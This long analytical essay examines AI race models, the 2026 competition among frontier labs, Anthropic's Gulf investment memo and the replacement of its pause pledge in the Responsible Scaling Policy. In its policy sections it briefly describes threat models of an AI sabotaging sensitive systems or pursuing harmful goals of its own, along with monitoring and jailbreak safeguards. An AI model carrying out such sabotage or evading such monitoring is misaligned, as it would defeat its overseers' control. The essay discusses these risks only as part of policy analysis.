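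This is the strongest argument a safety-focused lab has for staying in front, but it depends on numbers close to the point where the conclusion reverses. If the delay left the careful lab with a 35% chance of leading instead of 30%, removing its own risk would bring the total down to 9.75%. Even with a 30% chance, a delay that removed the careful lab's own risk would lower the total if the rival's risk were below 12.5%. It would also lower the total, to 9.8%, if the careful lab shared safety research that cut the rival's risk from 15% to 14%.

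The example also assumes that danger, as well as profit, is winner-take-all, meaning that only the leader's AI can cause a catastrophe. If instead both labs' systems are dangerous whoever leads, with independent risks of 5% for the careful lab and 15% for its rival, the total risk is about 19%. The careful lab can then lower it to 15% by making its own system safe, however far it falls behind.

The lab also has to be right about its own risk. If both labs carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 10%, and a delay that halves one lab's risk lowers the total to 8.5%. But each lab may sincerely believe that its own risk is 5% and the other's is 15%. Both would then refuse to delay because they thought refusing was safer, and both would be wrong. Anthropic has earned better safety grades than most of its competitors, but those grades don't establish a threefold difference in the risk of catastrophe.

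This example holds both labs' behavior fixed, apart from the one delay. According to the race-to-the-top argument, a careful leader also lowers the rival's 15%, which would make falling behind even more harmful. It's equally possible that a fast leader frightens its rival into cutting corners, in which case slowing down would help. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out how each side responds.

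### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

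If the winning team's AI works, that team gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. At *e* = 1, losing is therefore as bad as a disaster. The 60/40 split corresponds to *e* = 1/3, because the loser gets two-thirds as much as the winner.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. There are *n* teams, and their skill varies at random between 0 and *μ*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* to the team, but only if the AI works, so the gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*. The loss is the extra chance of a disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

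With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, the formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Winner takes all (*e* = 1) | 60/40 split (*e* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 75% | 25% |
| Only their own skill | 83% | 75% |
| Everyone's skill | 83% | 52% |

A less lopsided prize lowers the danger in every row, though by very different amounts, and adding a team can raise it again. In the first row, a third team raises the 60/40 figure from 25% to 50%. This result is uncomfortable for a company that joined the race to make it safer, but the model assumes all teams have the same motives. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a newcomer that is more careful than the rest.

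They suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by companies to share extreme profits. In the model, such a promise would help if it left the losers with more.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models speed directly by letting labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is about 2.72. If *κ* is zero, the prize is a lottery in which a head start doesn't help. If *κ* is very large, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. In Gan's main case, *κ* is 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

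A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough risk. For *N* identical labs, the threshold is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is the monthly discount on future money and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* = 0.25% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative risk per month. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the month for 0.25 points, because the rule delays all of them equally and nobody's odds change. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

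In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The racing labs' risk falls to 49% if arriving early matters half as much, and rises to 81% if it matters twice as much. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and treats them as inputs, not measurements. When he starts from 25% instead, the threshold drops to 1.7 points and the contest accounts for less of the risk.

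In Gan's model, if just one lab holds back, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve, but the delay in the second illustration raised the risk. The results differ because Gan assumes that the labs are equally dangerous and that each adds to the risk whether or not it leads. A lab will not accept his result if it thinks its rivals are much more dangerous than itself, but it has less of an excuse for racing if it doubts this.

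Unlike these two models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two profit-seeking firms watch each other and respond over time. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold each other to a safe pace. When the danger is high, they can keep to the safe pace, but an unconditional race is no longer stable. Restraint works because each firm knows that breaking away could restart the race and put both firms' profits at risk. If firms can hide what their internal models can do, a cheater gains a longer head start and restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse. Teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety, and the team has no later chance to reward restraint.

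Real people may be less patient than the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The experiment was only a game, but it suggests that a lab that delays once may find it harder to be careful the next time. The illustrations leave out this effect.

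### The forecast in late 2026

Anthropic's forecast is about the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models, so strictly speaking, it can't be proved wrong before 2027. But if some companies were about to get too far ahead to catch, there should have been signs of it by the end of 2026.

The leading labs stayed very close. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. On that score, the lead passed back and forth between OpenAI and Google four times in seven months:

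| Date | Model that took the lead | Score | Margin over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | (starting point) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 1.1 |

OpenAI took about eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about eight points, so a one-point lead represents roughly a month of progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, was about a point and a half behind the leader. The uncertainty around each score is several times larger than these margins, so the true order may have been different, but no lab was far ahead.

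Anthropic did better later in the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December. Earlier Claude models were the first to reach two lower scores that Raschka cites, one in June and one in September. This may be the start of a lasting lead, but half a year is too short to tell.

Sales moved even faster than scores. By May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up." Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's sales had grown from a yearly rate of $4 billion in July 2025 to $47 billion, against an estimated $30 billion to $33 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic is therefore good evidence that a company can overtake an established leader. Customers who switch that quickly can also switch back, so a company that falls behind loses sales but may be able to regain them.

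The narrower reading of the forecast, that only newcomers would be shut out, doesn't look much better. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a model level with OpenAI's best reasoning model on Epoch AI's index by July 2025. A year later Moonshot, a Chinese start-up also founded in 2023, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. The company described its performance as approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

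Open-weight models in general have trailed the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. For each open-weight release, Raschka measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and still the best open-weight model, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. These figures show no sign that the leaders are pulling away.

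The gap is wider in some fields. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap may be larger than any public comparison shows. If AI progress sped up, a three-month lag would mean a bigger difference in ability.

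Catching up has also taken less computing power than the deck implied. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half of what Anthropic had planned for Claude-Next. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier and, on a speculative estimate, took about eleven times as much computing power.

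Competition for customers also now extends beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly," Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They also report a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. Anthropic nevertheless included a version of its 2023 claim in its 2026 prospectus.

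A lab that paused for three months in 2026 would have had to lower its prices, because its model would have been about as good as one that anyone could download. It would probably not have been shut out forever, which was the danger described in the deck. How much it would have lost overall depends on how the market divides. In May 2026 the sales of Anthropic and OpenAI split almost exactly 60/40, as in the milder case of the first illustration. If future profits divided the same way, a delay as costly as the one in that example could be worthwhile, but only if it removed most of the risk.

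## The 2025 memo on taking Gulf investment

If Anthropic's 2023 forecast was right, 2025 and 2026 were the worst years for a frontier lab to run short of money. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei sent staff a long message on the company's chat system on July 20, 2025. He told them Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, two monarchies whose rulers control very large state funds. Amodei had argued in public that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, so he needed to explain the plan. WIRED obtained the message, usually called a memo, and published parts of it.

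### Amodei's case for the money

Amodei wrote that investors in the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available. Anthropic's latest funding round had brought in $3.5 billion. He told staff that without Gulf capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Rivals were already taking Gulf money. Kurko (2025) notes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that a UAE state-owned investor was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data-center project. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined President Trump on a tour of the Gulf in May 2025, but Anthropic did not. Amodei called the situation a race to the bottom, in which companies gained by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East." Because the industry had no common position, Anthropic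 had to act alone. Amodei wanted it to partly catch up with its rivals "while remaining less objectionable" than they were.

Amodei proposed limiting the investors to "narrowly scoped," "purely financial" stakes, so that they gained no leverage over the company. He distinguished such stakes from large AI data centers in the region, which Anthropic opposed because they could give authoritarian governments a powerful technology. The distinction is reasonable, because a government with a data center in its territory could seize the chips, try to copy the models that run on them, or threaten to cut off the power. A shareholder without votes can only sell its shares or decline to buy more.

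In the memo, Amodei wrote that the investment would enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled" about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He also thought investors could gain some "soft power" without formal rights, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round has a reason to please them. And he worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums unless it agreed to some of the things it wanted to avoid.

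Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had argued that democracies must be strong enough in AI to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states. But it isn't necessarily hypocritical to want a rule for everyone and act as others do until it exists. A politician, for example, can support limits on campaign donations and still accept large ones before the limits become law.

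That defense works best if one company's refusal would achieve little, which is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. In this case Amodei evidently didn't expect competitors to follow Anthropic's example, and he proposed that Anthropic partly follow theirs. Refusing investment can be very expensive, so perhaps he was right that no other lab would have copied a refusal.

### Refusing Saudi money in 2024

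Anthropic had faced a similar choice a year earlier. In early 2024, the bankruptcy managers of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, put its stake of about 8% in Anthropic up for sale to repay customers. CNBC reported, in a story summarized by The Block, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. A source told CNBC that executives cited national security. Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but weren't otherwise involved in the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

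The refusal cost Anthropic very little, because FTX was selling existing shares and Anthropic would not have received any of the Saudis' money. If losing a rich bidder lowered the price, FTX's creditors bore the loss. The decision may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would turn down capital it needed.

The founders evidently didn't use their veto against Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the UAE. The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, which agreed to pay about $500 million. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought another $50 million of the shares, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

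Critics of the memo overstated the change a little, because Abu Dhabi already had a stake in Anthropic's success. Kurko called the memo an about-face, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called it a major reversal in which Amodei had put money ahead of his conscience. What was new in 2025 was that Anthropic itself would seek and spend Gulf money.

But the 2024 decision also raises a problem for Amodei's defense. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* drew on the same CNBC report, which described the FTX shares as Class B stock without voting rights. That is about as purely financial as a stake can be, yet Anthropic's executives still considered a Saudi purchase a security risk. They may have had a reason that applied only to Saudi Arabia. If not, they were either too strict in 2024 or too relaxed in 2025.

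### What the Gulf funds bought

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, was the first to invest after the memo. About six weeks later, on September 2, 2025, it announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round (QIA, 2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named QIA a "significant" investor. Neither side disclosed the size of the stake, according to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025). Zawya reports that QIA invested again in February and May 2026.

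Abu Dhabi's main vehicle is MGX, an investment firm that Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 launched in 2024. MGX co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, joined the one in May and bought more shares when the company went public, as Varghese recounts in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

| Date | Gulf investor | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala, through a subsidiary | about $500 million of FTX's nonvoting shares |
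| 2024 | Hussain Sajwani | $50 million of FTX's shares |
| September 2025 | QIA | part of the $13 billion round |
| February 2026 | QIA and MGX | parts of the $30 billion round |
| May 2026 | QIA and MGX | parts of the $65 billion round |
| November 2026 | MGX | shares in the public listing |

The amounts are mostly unclear, and the few available figures for MGX are hard to reconcile. Shortly before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. But in November an MGX spokesperson said the firm had an unrealized gain (profit on shares it hasn't sold) of about $20 billion, based on that day's closing price of $97.17.

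At that price the company was worth roughly $1.76 trillion, about 4.6 times its February valuation. So even $900 million invested in February would have gained at most about $3.3 billion. Shares from the May round would have gained no more than about 82%, so MGX would have had to supply nearly a third of that round to make the remaining $17 billion. It's more likely that MGX invested far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected or that it owned older, cheaper shares.

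Varghese says that MGX already held a stake before February, whereas EnterpriseAM called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer at that point. The arithmetic is more consistent with Varghese's account. This is a guess, but some of MGX's shares may have come from the FTX sale, since Mubadala helped found MGX. Sajwani values the shares he bought in that sale at $3 billion, sixty times what he paid.

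It's also unclear what voting rights the funds received in the 2025 and 2026 rounds. Those rights matter less now that the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

When Amodei wrote the memo, he had good reason to worry about capital. Anthropic's valuation was a small fraction of what it would later become, and its competitors were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. He couldn't know how fast Anthropic's sales would grow over the next year.

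In hindsight, the need for Gulf money looks much weaker. Anthropic raised $108 billion in its next three private rounds. When MGX was negotiating to invest a few hundred million dollars in February, Bloomberg expected the round to bring in more than $20 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported that Anthropic closed the round two days later at $30 billion. If MGX put in only what Bloomberg described, Anthropic could have gone without that money and still raised far more than it had set out to. Mowshowitz noted that by October most of the money Anthropic had raised was still unspent.

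These figures don't settle the matter, because Gulf funds may have supplied much more in other rounds. An extra bidder can also push up the share price, so Anthropic can raise the same money by selling less of the company. And Anthropic still has large bills to pay, including $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Still, it would be hard to argue from the public record that Anthropic would have fallen behind the frontier without money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

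Even a real need for capital wouldn't justify taking it from just anyone. Saudi money would also have helped Anthropic stay at the frontier. A data center in the Gulf, or a deal that gave an investor a board seat, might have too. A lab in a race can nearly always use more capital, and if falling behind means being shut out for good, almost any condition seems worth accepting. The limit therefore has to come from a judgment that some harms are unacceptable however much money is on offer.

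Amodei did make such a judgment when he ruled out giving Gulf investors control or leverage. But he set the limit in an internal message that became public only through a leak, and Anthropic could change such a limit without having to explain itself to anyone. He had also told staff that keeping to it might mean raising less money, so he expected the pressure to continue.

### Would a refusal have helped?

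The best argument for taking the money is that turning it down would have changed little. MGX also backed Anthropic's rivals, co-leading OpenAI's $122 billion round and joining a $20 billion round at xAI. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target, so it had plenty of money to invest. Abu Dhabi would have had a large stake in frontier AI whatever Anthropic did. And if Amodei is right that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, refusing would have put the more careful lab at a disadvantage.

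MGX has enough money to invest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which weakens another possible defense, that every dollar it puts into Anthropic is a dollar less for OpenAI.

Refusing the investment would have kept some profit out of the hands of Gulf rulers. MGX would have earned something by investing elsewhere, but its $20 billion gain gives a rough idea of the amount. That is a huge sum for a company to help an authoritarian government earn, but these governments were already very rich. QIA alone manages more than $580 billion, so a gain of this size probably makes little difference to what a Gulf ruler can afford to do.

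### Influence over Anthropic

Influence is a more serious worry than enrichment because it could affect how Anthropic builds and sells its models. The soft power Amodei described depends on repeated investment, and QIA invested in three rounds in a row, while MGX invested in two rounds and then in the listing. From September 2025 until it went public, Anthropic had a steady financial reason to stay on good terms with at least one Gulf government.

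MGX also has interests beyond financial returns. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its co-founder G42 is an AI company with its own interests in where labs put their computing power. Anthropic can limit the rights attached to MGX's shares, but that wouldn't remove these other interests.

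Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard and calls it "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors." In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. The paper warned that China's government uses AI to censor speech and repress minorities. It did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle describes as a repressive dictatorship, owns part of Anthropic.

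Anthropic's defenders could answer that the paper was about which countries build and control the strongest AI, and a minority shareholder does neither. The UAE and Qatar are also American security partners, while China is a rival. The investments weren't secret either, since Anthropic listed QIA among its investors in its own announcement. But Anthropic chose to frame its argument around authoritarian governments in general, not only America's rivals, so it could have added a sentence disclosing that two such governments held its shares. Biddle has a stronger case against this omission than against the investment itself, which Amodei had at least tried to justify.

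The omission doesn't show that Abu Dhabi had any say over the paper. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid offending a shareholder, or may have thought the stake irrelevant. To show influence, a critic would need to identify a decision that Anthropic would otherwise have made differently and some sign that the investor wanted the change. If Anthropic dropped its objection to large Gulf data centers just as MGX agreed to a new investment, that would be much stronger evidence than MGX's current stake.

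Some evidence suggests that investors in general have had trouble influencing Amodei. In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published a profile of him, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried in translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Some investors complained that he seemed not to listen even to experienced technology figures, including on serious threats to the company such as its dispute with the Pentagon. One said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These unnamed investors may not include any from the Gulf, though, and Amodei had already taken a public stand in the disputes they mention. An investor could have more success with a quiet request on something he cares less about, and would then have no reason to complain to a reporter.

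MGX's stakes in rival labs also affect what it is likely to want. If a delay lets OpenAI take the lead, an investor with similar stakes in both labs loses much less than one that owns only Anthropic, because its OpenAI stake gains part of what its Anthropic stake loses. In principle, MGX should therefore mind a safety delay less than most shareholders would. But it can also walk away from Anthropic more easily, which gives it more soft power if it ever wants something else.

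Since the listing, Anthropic can sell new shares on the stock market, so it depends less on the few funds that can invest very large sums. Gulf investors may regain some influence if share prices fall while Anthropic's computing bills continue, because a sovereign fund can still buy when other investors are nervous.

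## The pledge to pause and its replacement in 2026

Anthropic published its best-known limit on itself, unlike Amodei's limits on Gulf investment, which became public only through a leak. In September 2023, the company pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the policy's most demanding thresholds within two years.

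### How the pledge worked

Under the policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with little expertise make biological weapons, Anthropic needed matching safeguards before it could go on. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do.

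In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures," where scaling means training more powerful models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, was still described in its own text as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

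Anthropic hoped the pledge would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a product. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal for him. He says he mainly wanted companies to feel embarrassed if they missed a standard they had set for themselves (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic could also revise the policy, which had an exception in case competitors were reckless.

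### Requirements that loosened before they applied

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024 and admitted in its version history that it had not fully followed the old one. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed them with the promised safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. The new version allowed six months between rounds of tests. It also dropped the fixed margin because Anthropic didn't think anyone could measure it reliably yet. A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards.

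These changes were fairly sensible, and Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. But when its practice didn't match its policy, it mostly changed the policy.

Two changes in spring 2025 matter more because Anthropic made them shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3. On March 31 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it had a model at the current one. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect model weights from theft by skilled employees ("sophisticated insiders"). It released Opus 4 eight days later. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company that same week.

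Anthropic justified the May change by saying that ASL-3 mainly guards against large numbers of people getting access to an unprotected model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic reached this view a week before the stricter standard would have applied. Karnofsky says some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorized access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. If the old standard did require this, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or break its policy.

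This is the closest the pledge is known to have come to delaying a model, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have named a model that the pledge did delay. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. In April 2026, Mowshowitz found the market's probability near 0%.

The lack of a pause doesn't prove the pledge failed, because a company whose safeguards are always ready never needs to pause. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy. But he says the old policy never seemed to make people sacrifice all their other objectives to meet its safety goals.

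By early 2026 Anthropic was close to crossing another threshold, which was building a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

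### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. In the table, a "strong argument" means a detailed case, backed by evidence, that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Security Level 4 is a standard from the research organization RAND, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights.

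| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument covering misuse and theft |
| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near Level 4 |
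| Sabotage by an AI with wide access to sensitive systems | Describe the AI's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| Dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering outside attackers, company insiders and the AI itself, probably with security near Level 4 |

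The recommendations get stricter as the danger grows, but Anthropic's own plans don't keep up with them. Anthropic promises specific protections for the weapons thresholds, but for sabotage it promises mainly to report on the situation. For the fastest research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same safeguards if labs had good information about one another. But labs know little about one another's safeguards, so the starting point will often determine which safeguards Anthropic ends up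 with.

The new policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It has met some of them, including one to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. A company can make real progress this way, but it no longer has to stop if it misses a goal.

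Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the risk.

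### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which covers three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead."

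In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their level of protection, and will delay if it needs more time to do so.

The third situation covers Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards at a similar cost, which won't necessarily involve a delay.

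None of these promises applies to a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic has described that situation as the main danger since 2023, and the leading labs were very close on public test scores for most of 2026. Even if Anthropic were ahead, it would need clear evidence about models its rivals keep secret. Karnofsky admits that labs find it very hard to know one another's position and says the appendix's benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

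Anthropic softened this impression in version 3.1, published in April 2026, by clarifying that it could still pause in other cases. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix didn't require it. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but a promise to consider pausing is almost impossible to break.

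### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted by Semafor. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

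Anthropic also cited slow regulation and ambiguous thresholds. For example, Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies end.

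Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the higher security levels alone. It cited RAND's judgment that Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

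Karnofsky gives another reason, which better explains the timing. He writes that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company," because the policy would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. If he is right, the pledge was making the company's safety assessments less trustworthy because a pause had started to look like a real possibility.

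Most of the other reasons were not new. METR's 2023 proposal had already discussed what to do if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. By 2026, though, Anthropic was closer to having to act on the pledge. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get the necessary security in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting Anthropic's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

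### Did investors have anything to do with it?

Anthropic mentions neither investor pressure nor a need to raise money in its announcement or the policy, though it acknowledges that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities." Karnofsky predicts that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and would probably help other developers raise money and recruit staff. He also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

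Anthropic closed its $30 billion funding round in the same month as the rewrite, but the timing is weak evidence that investors asked for the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months.

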